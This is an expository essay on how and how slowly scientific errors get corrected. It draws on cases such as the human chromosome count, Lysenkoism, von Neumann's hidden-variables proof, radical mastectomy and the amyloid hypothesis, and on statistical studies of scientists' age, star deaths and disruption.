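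Chromosomes were hard to count because they lie in a tangle, and biologists of Painter's time cut cells into very thin slices, which could leave pieces of one chromosome in different slices. A biologist who expected 48 might look again after counting 46, in case two were hidden behind others, but would stop after counting 48. If all researchers do this, they will get 48 whatever the true number is. Each study then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even forty confirmations are no evidence that the number is 48.

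Better methods did not immediately correct the error. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, also in Texas, accidentally discovered that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that in the same research he counted 48 chromosomes in all four skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells.

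At the end of 1955, in Lund, Sweden, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan treated laboratory-grown cells from human embryos with Hsu's solution and with colchicine, a chemical from crocuses that stops cell division at the point where chromosomes are most compact. They then squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they wrote that they "were surprised to find" that 46 predominated in 261 exact counts in tissue from four embryos. Two colleagues in Lund had already become convinced that 48 was wrong, but according to Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes*, they told Levan and did not publish.

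Other biologists accepted the new number within a few years, almost without dissent. Painter was deeply embarrassed. Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024) reports that Tjio went back to old textbooks and could clearly count 46 chromosomes in some of the photographs printed next to the wrong number. Harper, who reassessed the discovery 50 years later, thinks it needed several technical advances, but also that the accepted number had influenced how researchers read their slides. Bruner and Postman's subjects had made a similar mistake when they saw a red six of spades and identified it as an ordinary card.

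### What ended each error

The time to correction depends heavily on when one starts counting. These dates are approximate:

| Error | First serious evidence | Evidence that was hard to dismiss | Most experts gave up the error | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents do not move | 1912 | mid-1950s | 1966–68 | 55 years, or about 12 |
| Bad air causes childbed fever | 1795 | 1847–49 | about 1880 | 85 years, or about 30 |
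| Bacteria do not cause ulcers | 1982 | 1988 | 1994 | 12 years, or 6 |
| Humans have 48 chromosomes | 1921 | 1956 | late 1950s | more than 35 years, or less than 5 |

New instruments or techniques mattered in all four cases, but they came closest to settling the question by themselves in the case of the chromosomes. Once biologists could see 46 separate shapes, there was little left to argue about. In geology, the new measurements met real opposition but persuaded opponents, including Le Pichon, Wilson and Gilluly, who all reversed positions they had defended in print. Ulcer specialists also changed their minds in mid-career, after ordinary clinical trials that needed no new technology except a way to detect the bacterium.

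Childbed fever is the only one of the four cases in which a new generation may have been decisive. Many of the doctors who had rejected Semmelweis's reform retired or died in the 30 years between it and Pasteur's discovery. But their successors also had germ theory, so it is impossible to tell how many of the old opponents would have rejected Pasteur's evidence too. The other three cases give little support to Planck's principle, although a list limited to errors that evidence defeated will overstate how well evidence works.

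The cases also differ in whether scientists already had the means to test the claim. Geologists needed ships and magnetometers, and researchers counting chromosomes needed a way to spread the chromosomes apart. But the doctors who rejected Semmelweis could have repeated his test in any maternity ward.

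## Historical cases in which authority, politics or money delayed correction

### Lysenko and the Soviet state

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the idea of genes and believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Biologists who doubted this could test it, but their tests did not stop the state from making his views official doctrine in 1948 and suppressing genetics. Genetics returned to Soviet teaching only after 1964.

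Soviet genetics had been strong in the 1920s. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and built a national network of breeding stations. Then Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, harvests collapsed, and the government wanted quick results. Lysenko offered vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), researchers in three countries had already studied the technique without seeing higher yields. In 1929 four Soviet experts called it promising but advised thorough testing. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it anyway. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce new crop varieties, but Lysenko promised them in two or three.

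By 1935 vernalization clearly took far too much labour and could even do harm, because treated seeds were less likely to germinate. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that suited Stalin. In April 1937 he complained that the leaders of the Soviet agricultural academy gave his work too little support, and soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president and two of his deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The next year he and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

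Even so, geneticists kept teaching and continued to criticise Lysenko until 1948. In October 1947 he asked Stalin for protection. Stalin, who also believed in the inheritance of acquired traits, promised him the party's support and personally reviewed the speech Lysenko was to give at the academy's next session. Lysenko had meanwhile promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about 20 times the usual harvest.

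The session opened in Moscow on 31 July 1948, with about 700 people present. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, and the party expelled him. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. In all, several thousand people lost their posts or were demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

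Fear also made the evidence unreliable. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the session that he had followed Lysenko's biology. An official who believed him would have credited Lysenko with one of the geneticists' successes.

Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin's death in 1953 by making new promises to Nikita Khrushchev. Physicists were safer because the state needed nuclear weapons and had dropped a plan to condemn quantum physics and relativity. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko. Over the next two years, geneticists got laboratories inside physics institutes. Lysenko lost his protection when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, but the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy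 from 1965 to 1978.

The Lysenko case is weak evidence against experiment and criticism as a method, because most Soviet geneticists never believed him and biologists in other countries kept working, discovering the structure of DNA in 1953. It is much better evidence against the idea that science corrects itself regardless of outside conditions, since the correction took about 30 years from the failure of vernalization and came with a change of Soviet leader.

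Interference in science is a matter of degree, and Lysenko's case is the extreme. Somebody always pays scientists, appoints them and decides what they may publish. A defender of self-correction can rightly say that in Lysenko's case the state had suspended the ordinary working of science. But if the defender sets aside every case in which such people interfered, the thesis will apply only to communities that have never existed.

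### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Few physicists wanted to disagree with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, though nobody threatened those who did. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Some physicists, including Einstein, suspected that the theory was incomplete and that particles have further properties, known as hidden variables, that settle each result in advance. In 1932 von Neumann argued that nobody could add such variables without changing the theory in essential respects.

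Von Neumann's proof uses the rule that, for any two quantities X and Y, the average of X + Y equals the average of X plus the average of Y. This is obvious when an experimenter can measure X and Y together and add the results. In quantum mechanics the rule also holds for quantities that nobody can measure together, which is not obvious. Von Neumann applied it to imaginary groups of particles that share the same hidden variables. Within such a group every measurement of X gives the same result, so the average is that result, and the rule becomes a rule about individual results.

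For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction always gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. Let X be the spin along one axis and Y the spin along another at right angles to it. In quantum mechanics, finding X + Y requires a separate measurement along the direction halfway between the two axes, which always gives +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). If hidden variables fixed all three results and the rule held for each electron, the third result would be the sum of the other two, which can only be −2, 0 or 2, so no hidden variables can obey the rule.

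But they don't have to obey it. Suppose an experimenter prepares many electrons whose spins point exactly halfway between the axes. X averages 0.71, Y averages 0.71, and X + Y is 1.41 every time. The averages add up even though the individual results never could. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the averages.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, published this objection in 1935 and wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". Hardly any physicists cited her. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. In 1966, 31 years after Hermann, John Bell made the same objection without knowing of hers. David Mermin wrote in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993) that many generations of graduate students "were beaten into submission" by the claim that von Neumann had proved such theories impossible. *John Bell and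 the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's reputation.

Some philosophers of physics deny that there was a mistake. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argued that Bell had misread the argument, and Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argued that Hermann had too. They disagree with Bell about what X + Y means when nobody can measure X and Y together. According to Dieks, von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the two averages, which makes the rule true by definition. Von Neumann then proved that a hidden-variable theory cannot represent every such quantity by an operator, the kind of mathematical object that stands for a measurable quantity in quantum mechanics. That result is correct, and it does not rule out Bohm's theory.

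Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's assumptions also allow X + Y to be defined as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two operators. The rule is then a real assumption, and he had no reason to impose it on groups with the same hidden variables. They also point out that he concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" if a deeper description existed, which is more than he had shown. The argument continues in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021), which sides with Bub and Dieks, and in *Hidden Variables* (2024), which suggests that a mistranslated German verb may have led people to think von Neumann was offering a proof.

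Both sides accept that Bohm's theory is consistent, so they disagree mainly about how to interpret von Neumann's book. The evidence on how much harm the book did is mixed. Louis de Broglie, who had invented an early version of Bohm's theory, admitted in the 1950s that he had overrated the theorem. But according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he abandoned his theory because of criticism at a conference in 1927, five years before the book appeared.

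Dieks reports that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read a 1933 version of Hermann's essay and took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory. Hermann then published her criticism in an obscure philosophical series, left it out of the summary she wrote for a scientific journal, and concluded that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables. Physicists also had a reason for indifference unrelated to von Neumann, because Bohm's theory predicts the same results as ordinary quantum mechanics. Wolfgang Pauli compared it to a cheque that nobody can cash.

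The delay may still have slowed physics, because someone who had followed up Hermann's objection in the 1930s might have asked the question that led Bell to his theorem. When Bell worked out how Bohm's theory had escaped the proof, he saw that it let distant particles affect each other instantly, and he asked whether every hidden-variable theory must do so. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) describes how Bell then proved that no hidden-variable theory without such influences can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and how physicists later tested this in the laboratory.

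### Radical mastectomy

Surgeons' trust in William Halsted did much more harm to women with breast cancer than physicists' mistaken trust in von Neumann did to physicists, who lost an interesting research topic. At the end of the nineteenth century Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, taught that breast cancer spreads slowly outwards from the tumour. He therefore removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit in one piece. This operation, the radical mastectomy, left women with a hollow chest wall and often a badly swollen arm. It was the standard American treatment for about 70 years.

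Halsted's mastectomy made some sense in his day, when women came to him with tumours up to five inches across. Part of its appeal, Bland (1981) argues in *The Halsted Mastectomy*, was that it put American surgeons ahead of general practitioners at home and of the leading German surgeons abroad. Montini and Graham (2015), in *Entrenched practices and other biases*, report that when the cancer came back, surgeons concluded that they had operated too late or removed too little, a line of reasoning by which no death could count as evidence against the operation.

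In 1941 Robert McWhirter in Scotland began treating patients with radiation and a simple mastectomy, which removes only the breast. In 1961 George Crile, a surgeon in Cleveland, reported that women who had smaller operations lived as long as those who had a radical mastectomy. His colleagues could fairly object that the two groups of women might have differed in other ways. Assigning women to operations at random would have addressed this objection, but many surgeons also opposed that. Akerlof and Michaillat quote the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal, who called it "scientific Russian roulette". Radical mastectomies still made up 86 per cent of American operations for breast cancer in 1968.

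Radical mastectomy persisted partly because of how surgeons qualified. Akerlof and Michaillat point out that trainees became breast surgeons by performing the operation well, without having to read Crile. Surgeons who performed smaller operations also took a professional risk. Bernard Fisher of the University of Pittsburgh recalled in Pitt Med's *Bernard Fisher brought the scientific method to breast cancer treatment* that some institutions considered such operations malpractice.

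Fisher had found in laboratory work that cancer cells enter the bloodstream early, which implied that cutting out more tissue around the tumour would not catch them. In August 1971 his network of hospitals began a randomised trial to test this. Doctors first examined each woman's armpit for signs of cancer in the lymph nodes. The 1,079 women without such signs had a radical mastectomy, a simple mastectomy with radiation, or a simple mastectomy alone. Surgeons removed the last group's nodes only if cancer appeared there later. The 586 women with such signs had either a radical mastectomy or a simple one with radiation.

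The first results, published in 1977, showed no advantage for the radical operation. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) gives the death rates over the longer period:

| Signs of cancer in the nodes | Treatment | Death rate relative to radical mastectomy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Simple mastectomy and radiation | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
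| No | Simple mastectomy alone | 1.03 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| Yes | Simple mastectomy and radiation | 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.27 |

A value of 1 means equal death rates, and all three intervals include it. The trial could not exclude a difference in survival of a few percentage points, but Halsted's theory implied a large one. The lymph nodes provided more direct evidence. According to *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence*, about 45 per cent of the women who had their nodes removed at the start had cancer in those nodes. Random assignment should have made the share similar among the women who kept their nodes and had no radiation, yet only 18.5 per cent of them later needed the nodes removed. Much of the cancer that Halsted had wanted to cut out therefore never caused trouble in the armpit.

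Surgeons had begun to abandon the radical mastectomy before Fisher, who usually gets the credit for ending it, published his results. Kleinman and colleagues found that its share of breast cancer operations in American hospitals fell from 49 per cent in 1972–74 to 14 per cent in 1978–80. Most surgeons switched to a modified version that spared the chest muscles but still removed the breast and most or all of the lymph nodes. Montini and Graham think evidence played only a supporting part. Women's groups encouraged patients to refuse the operation, magazines with millions of readers covered the dispute, and mammograms found tumours so small that such drastic surgery was hard to justify.

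Some financial incentives favoured mastectomy and others favoured lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a little tissue around it. At one New York hospital in the 1980s, surgeons earned more from a mastectomy. But women who had a lumpectomy also needed radiotherapy, so hospitals and radiologists gained from the smaller operation.

The Atlantic's *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* (2013) reports that one surgeon in Fisher's later lumpectomy trials had falsified data on 99 cases, and that the fraud became public in 1994. Fisher's group reanalysed the data without those cases and reached the same conclusions, which was possible because many other surgeons had contributed patients.

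Correction took about 20 years from Crile's report, or only a few years from Fisher's first results. Surgeons could reasonably doubt Crile's figures in 1961, but those doubts did not justify resisting a trial.

### Bloodletting

Doctors took even longer to give up bleeding their patients. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with those bled later. The death rate was 76 per cent higher among those bled early. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett of Edinburgh reported that none of the 105 pneumonia patients he had treated without bleeding had died. More than a third had died when bleeding was routine at the same hospital. Yet William Osler's standard medical textbook recommended local bleeding for robust patients in 1909, and later editions kept the advice until 1942.

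Neither comparison was randomised. Doctors may have bled the sickest patients first, and care at the Edinburgh hospital may have improved in other ways. But the differences were large enough to justify better tests, and doctors did not think it was their job to run them. The historian John Harley Warner, whom Akerlof and Michaillat quote, found that they relied on their own experience with patients and would not give up a treatment "on account of somebody else's numbers". This experience was a poor guide because most pneumonia patients recovered even when doctors bled them. A doctor who saw two out of three get better would naturally think the treatment had helped.

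### The amyloid hypothesis

Unlike the dispute about bloodletting, the dispute about Alzheimer's disease is unresolved, so nobody can yet say whether it is a case of delayed correction.

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps, or plaques, of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and that the other damage follows from it. The best evidence for this amyloid hypothesis is genetic. Rare mutations in three genes cause the disease in middle age, and all three affect how the body makes amyloid. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of one of these genes and usually develop plaques by middle age. A rare variant of the same gene, found in Icelanders, reduces the production of amyloid and protects against the disease.

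Critics say that this evidence hardened into an orthodoxy. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen researchers for the medical news site STAT, who said that believers in amyloid had for decades influenced which grants, papers and appointments succeeded. They described much the same favouritism that Akerlof and Michaillat assume in their model. Such favouritism need not be malicious, because reviewers who are sure that amyloid is the cause will see a proposal to study infections as a waste of money. Ruth Itzhaki, a British researcher who suspects that herpes viruses contribute to the disease, has complained that she struggled for years to get her work funded.

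These complaints are hard to assess. Unsuccessful applicants usually think the reviewers were wrong, and a funding body with limited money has to turn down most ideas. An outsider would need to compare rejected proposals with equally good ones about amyloid, which interviews alone do not allow. By the 2020s most of the experimental drugs in trials for Alzheimer's disease had targets other than amyloid, so rival ideas were by then receiving support. Some have since failed too. In a trial reported in 2025, the herpes drug valacyclovir did not slow the decline of patients with early Alzheimer's disease.

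In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that a particular cluster of amyloid molecules impaired memory in rats, which seemed to support the hypothesis. In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller wrote in *Science* that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs of tampering in the paper's images. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, after more than 2,000 citations. Ashe accepted that someone had manipulated images but stood by the conclusions, and Lesné did not agree to the retraction.

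Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis convincingly reject the suggestion, made in some newspapers, that the fraud misled the whole field for 16 years. They point out that the hypothesis was 14 years older than the paper and that the genetic evidence did not depend on it. Few other laboratories reported finding the cluster, and the main drugs were not designed to target it. The prominent paper stayed in the scientific record for 18 years despite its doctored images, but its removal does little to weaken the case for amyloid.

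Drug trials are a better test. Many drugs against amyloid failed, and some that reduced its production made patients slightly worse. Then in 2022 a trial of lecanemab, an antibody that clears plaques, succeeded. It followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21, so the drug slowed the decline by 27 per cent. If patients decline steadily, those on lecanemab took 18 months to get as bad as the others did in about 13. About one in eight people on lecanemab had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms, compared with fewer than one in fifty on placebo. A second antibody, donanemab, had a similarly modest effect in 2023.

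Critics think a drug that removes most of the supposed cause should have a larger effect, and they doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Defenders reply that plaques build up for about 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, and that by then other damage may continue even after the plaques are removed. They also point out that the antibody trials were a test the hypothesis could have failed, and it passed.

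The reply about timing is reasonable, but it can also excuse any failure. It would be more convincing if defenders said in advance which result would change their minds. The natural test is to treat people before they have symptoms. One such trial, of solanezumab, failed in 2023, but defenders could reply that the drug does not clear plaques. A failure with a drug that does clear them would be much harder to explain away, and a large success would resolve most of the criticism. In 2026 researchers still disagree about whether amyloid is the main cause of the disease, one cause among several, or mostly a sign of something else.

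### When companies pay for the research

The makers of lecanemab and donanemab paid for the trials of their own drugs, as is normal in medicine. Sismondo, in *Cultures of Trial and Error*, argues that companies also design the trials, have professional writers draft the papers, recruit academics to sign them, and hire prominent doctors to repeat the results on speaking tours. A company can therefore delay a correction without forging anything, by leaving a failed trial unpublished or publishing many favourable papers that later reviewers will count. Sismondo cites an investigation by Jeanne Lenzer and Shannon Brownlee, who found that 73 per cent of the drugs they examined had won approval in the United States without studies that met the regulator's own basic criteria for evidence of effectiveness. Those drugs may work, but nobody has properly shown that they do. We cannot tell from Sismondo's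 examples how much longer errors last in industry-funded research than elsewhere. Companies also have a motive to expose errors when a rival's product depends on them.

### What case histories can show

Case histories reveal how correction was delayed, but they are less useful for measuring how much each obstacle mattered. A table of dates would not show that a surgeon explained every death by saying the operation came too late, or that a wheat breeder credited his success to a theory he had not used. But habit, fees, training and professional pride all supported Halsted's operation at the same time, and historians cannot observe what would have happened without one of them.

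These cases are even worse at showing how often science fails, because they leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet. Those may include the longest-lasting errors, and omitting them would make the average time to correction look too short.

Choosing cases with hindsight has the opposite effect and makes scientists look more stubborn than they are. Suppose 100 people each challenge an accepted theory in their field, and five of them are right. If their colleagues ignore all 100 for 30 years, historians will write about five neglected pioneers and forget the other 95. The colleagues will look foolish, although they were right 95 times out of 100. Whether they were too stubborn depends on how much time and money it would have taken to test all 100 challenges, and how much harm came from ignoring the five correct ones.

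Dissenters' complaints about their opponents don't show which dissenters are right. Crile thought that the leaders of his profession were too attached to an old theory to look at his results, and he was right. Lysenko's supporters made the same complaint at the 1948 session, where one speaker after another said that geneticists had oppressed them.

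## Statistical studies of age, death and the acceptance of new ideas

Statistics can show better than case histories how stubborn scientists usually are. Planck's principle implies that older scientists should accept a new theory later than younger ones, and that fields should change when their leading members die. Researchers can check both predictions against many careers.

### Did older scientists accept new theories later?

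Many scientists have assumed that age makes scientists less open to new ideas. Thomas Huxley, who defended Darwin in public, said that men of science ought to be strangled on their sixtieth birthday, before age hardened them against new truths. Nintil, a blog that reviews the research on age and science, quotes him along with Lavoisier, who was pleased that young chemists no longer believed in phlogiston.

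David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas in *Planck's Principle*. They examined which of 67 British scientists had accepted the evolution of species by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The hold-outs tended to be older, but age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in who accepted evolution.

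Even if age explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance, the gap between generations can be large. Suppose a new theory wins over 65 per cent of young scientists and 35 per cent of old ones, and the two groups are equally large. Everyone in the field would notice that gap. Yet the correlation between youth and acceptance is only 0.3, and the share of the variation that age explains is the square of this, or 9 per cent. A figure below 10 per cent does rule out a clean split in which all the young accept the theory and all the old reject it, because age would then explain 100 per cent of the variation.

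Diamond later studied historians' reactions to cliometrics, the use of statistics and economic theory in economic history, and again found that age was a weak factor. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri found that older geologists adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, the reverse of what Planck would have expected. Bao, Lu and Li suggest in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026) that senior scientists may have broader experience to draw on, or less to lose. A professor with a permanent post can survive backing the wrong theory, but a student who does so may never get a job.

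*Planck's Principle and Jeans's Conversion* (Geoffrey Gorham, 1991) examines the case of James Jeans, a British physicist who defended classical physics against Planck's quantum hypothesis for years, then publicly accepted it in 1913. The case shows that a committed opponent can be persuaded, but Jeans was only in his mid-thirties, so it is weak evidence about older scientists.

Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) cite their work, along with Hull's and Gorham's, as tests that gave the principle little support. They explain that revolutionary theories are rare and that scientists of any age lose a great deal by ignoring one. A biologist who still rejected evolution in 1880, for example, would have had little to discuss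 with other biologists. In ordinary research, where no single result is so decisive, a powerful scientist may have much more influence over which ideas are considered.

### Comparing fields that lost a star

Azoulay and colleagues, who are economists, looked for this influence in the life sciences. They listed 12,935 elite researchers, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. Their average age at death was 61.

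The researchers next identified each dead scientist's fields without relying on who had worked with whom. They took every paper from the last five years of the scientist's life on which the scientist was the last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory). For each one, they used a PubMed tool that finds articles on similar subjects from their keywords, titles and abstracts, and they counted each resulting set as one subfield. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, wrote a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, and the tool found 72 related articles. The 452 scientists had 3,076 such subfields, most of them small and with little overlap.

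Research topics go in and out of fashion whether or not a leading scientist dies, so Azoulay and colleagues needed more than a count of papers before and after each death. They matched each subfield with others whose star was of similar age and still alive. To find these, they started from papers published in the same journal and year as the deceased star's papers, with similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields belonging to 5,809 living scientists.

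Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose outsiders publish 10 papers a year in both kinds of subfield. After the star's death they publish 7.6 a year, while in the control subfields, over the same years, the number falls to 7.0. The death did not make the number of papers go up, but it did make it fall less:

effect of the death = (7.6 ÷ 10) / (7.0 ÷ 10) − 1 = 8.6 per cent

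The figure in this invented example matches the study's. After a star's death, outsiders, meaning scientists who had never written a paper with the star, published 8.6 per cent more in the subfield than expected from the controls. The star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less. As in the example, the raw numbers fell in both groups, because interest in most topics fades. Outsiders wrote nearly nine-tenths of the papers to begin with, so the total rose by about 5 per cent relative to the controls, though this increase is too uncertain to rely on. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also rose for outsiders and fell for former co-authors, relative to the controls.

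The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have developed similarly if nobody had died. They did follow similar paths before the deaths, although the researchers had not matched them on this. Some deaths may also have been expected. A scientist with a long illness might wind down projects or prepare a successor, so the field could begin to change for reasons that have little to do with the death itself. Azoulay and colleagues therefore separated the 185 sudden deaths from the 229 that followed a long illness. Outsiders' contributions rose slowly but steadily after both kinds of death.

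The effect was concentrated in papers that other scientists went on to cite heavily. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations among all papers published in the same year:

| Citation rank of outsiders' papers | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, excluding the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, excluding the top 1% | +26% |
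| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures are indistinguishable from zero. The last is an increase from a very small base, since few subfields contain many papers in the top 1 per cent. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the death merely let in mediocre work that the star had rightly kept out.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but brought different ideas to them. The growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier articles, and the number of papers that did not cite the star grew about twice as much as the number that did. Most of the authors had done little or no work on the topic before. They were largely established scientists moving in from neighbouring subjects, rather than the new generation Planck expected to take over.

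### Why outsiders had stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues found that very few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling money and journals, as Lysenko had. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and only three others edited a journal. Excluding these six hardly changed the results.

Outsiders seem instead to have decided that it was not worth competing with the star. Their papers increased more after the death of a more eminent star, by 13 per cent when the star's citations were above the sample median and by 4 per cent when they were below it. A biologist with a new idea about yeast might reasonably have preferred to work on something else while Herskowitz was alive, because Herskowitz knew the subject better, his laboratory would probably reach any result first, and reviewers would compare every claim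 with his.

Such a deterrent can delay correction even if everyone behaves well. It also doesn't appear in the records of grant panels and journals, because the deterred researchers never write the papers that might have been rejected.

After a star's death, the star's allies may still have made it harder for outsiders to enter the subfield. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent where few of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels. Where many had, outsiders' papers fell by an estimated 8 per cent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect might have been a modest rise. Outsiders also appeared to enter less where the star's circle held more of the subfield's funding, and where the subfield's researchers worked on very similar problems or mostly wrote papers with one another. Many of these differences could be due to chance, and fields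 with powerful insiders may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. The evidence is therefore strongest that outsiders arrive after a star's death, weaker that stars deter them, and weakest that the star's allies block them.

Unlike the students in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the newcomers in this study had trained in other fields and had not adopted the star's opinions. A field that recruits mostly from its own laboratories may benefit much less when a star dies.

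### More papers are not more truth

Azoulay and colleagues measured papers, grants and citations. They did not assess whether the dead scientists had been wrong or the newcomers were right, and could hardly have done so for 3,076 subfields. If a star had been defending a sound but unfashionable theory, a rush of highly cited papers after the star's death could take the field in the wrong direction. Citations cannot show whether this happened, since scientists also cited the doctored Alzheimer's paper heavily.

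The newcomers' ideas mostly joined the field's existing beliefs rather than overturning them. The researchers checked whether later papers cited the new work in place of earlier work, and found little sign of radical change. The study therefore tests how easily new approaches enter a field, which affects how soon somebody finds an error but is very different from correcting one.

Scientists who moved into a dead star's subfield did not publish more in total, so they must have written fewer papers on other subjects. The stars had earned their eminence by doing valuable work, and a young field may need a dominant figure to keep it united while people agree on methods. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science would be better off if stars had less of this influence. They also warn against extending the results to particle physics, where whoever controls the accelerator is likely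 to favour insiders, or to pure mathematics, where people can work alone.

Another of their results fits poorly with Planck's view. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. When older stars died, the change in their subfields was small and hard to distinguish from zero. If scientists became greater obstacles as they aged, the deaths of older stars should have had the larger effect. A star of 50 may be a more intimidating competitor than one of 75 because the younger scientist is still at the height of their powers.

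### Do older scientists have fewer new ideas?

Few scientists die in mid-career, and most stay in their fields for decades. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied how their work changes over that time in a paper published in *Science* in May 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the team followed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, and measured age by years since first publication.

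They distinguished two kinds of originality. A paper is novel if it cites a new combination of earlier work. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the research it built on, as if it had made that research unnecessary. Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive over their careers. Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that ageing scientists "are not less creative, they are just creative differently".

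Scientists also cited research that was about one month older with each year of their careers. Cui's group called this the nostalgia effect. The paper a scientist cited most often had typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. Older scientists also seemed to pass on the habit, since papers cited older work after peer review than they had as preprints, which authors post before review.

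An increase of one month a year in the average age of a scientist's references suggests only a mild preference for older work. If a scientist stopped reading new work after their first publication, their references would get 12 months older every year, or 40 years older over a 40-year career. Cui's group found an increase of only three or four years over that time. Scientists evidently become attached to the ideas they learned early on, but they keep up with most of what comes later.

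Evans was harsher than Wu, and told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier draft of the work by Cui, Wu and Evans, gives the basis for the claim that they fight new ideas. A computer program sorted 236 million citations by purpose, and older scientists were more likely to cite younger ones critically. But the program counted any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as critical. This would include a chemist who writes that a colleague's method works at a higher temperature than her own, even if she has no objection to it. The draft also says that the study could not identify causes.

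### How to calculate disruption

The claim that disruption falls with age depends on an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. To calculate it for a paper, one looks at later papers and sorts them into three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper:

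disruption index = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a paper on soil bacteria cites two earlier studies. Six later papers cite it but neither earlier study, two cite it together with one of the earlier studies, and two cite only the earlier studies. The soil paper's index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4, which suggests that readers have begun to use it in place of the earlier studies.

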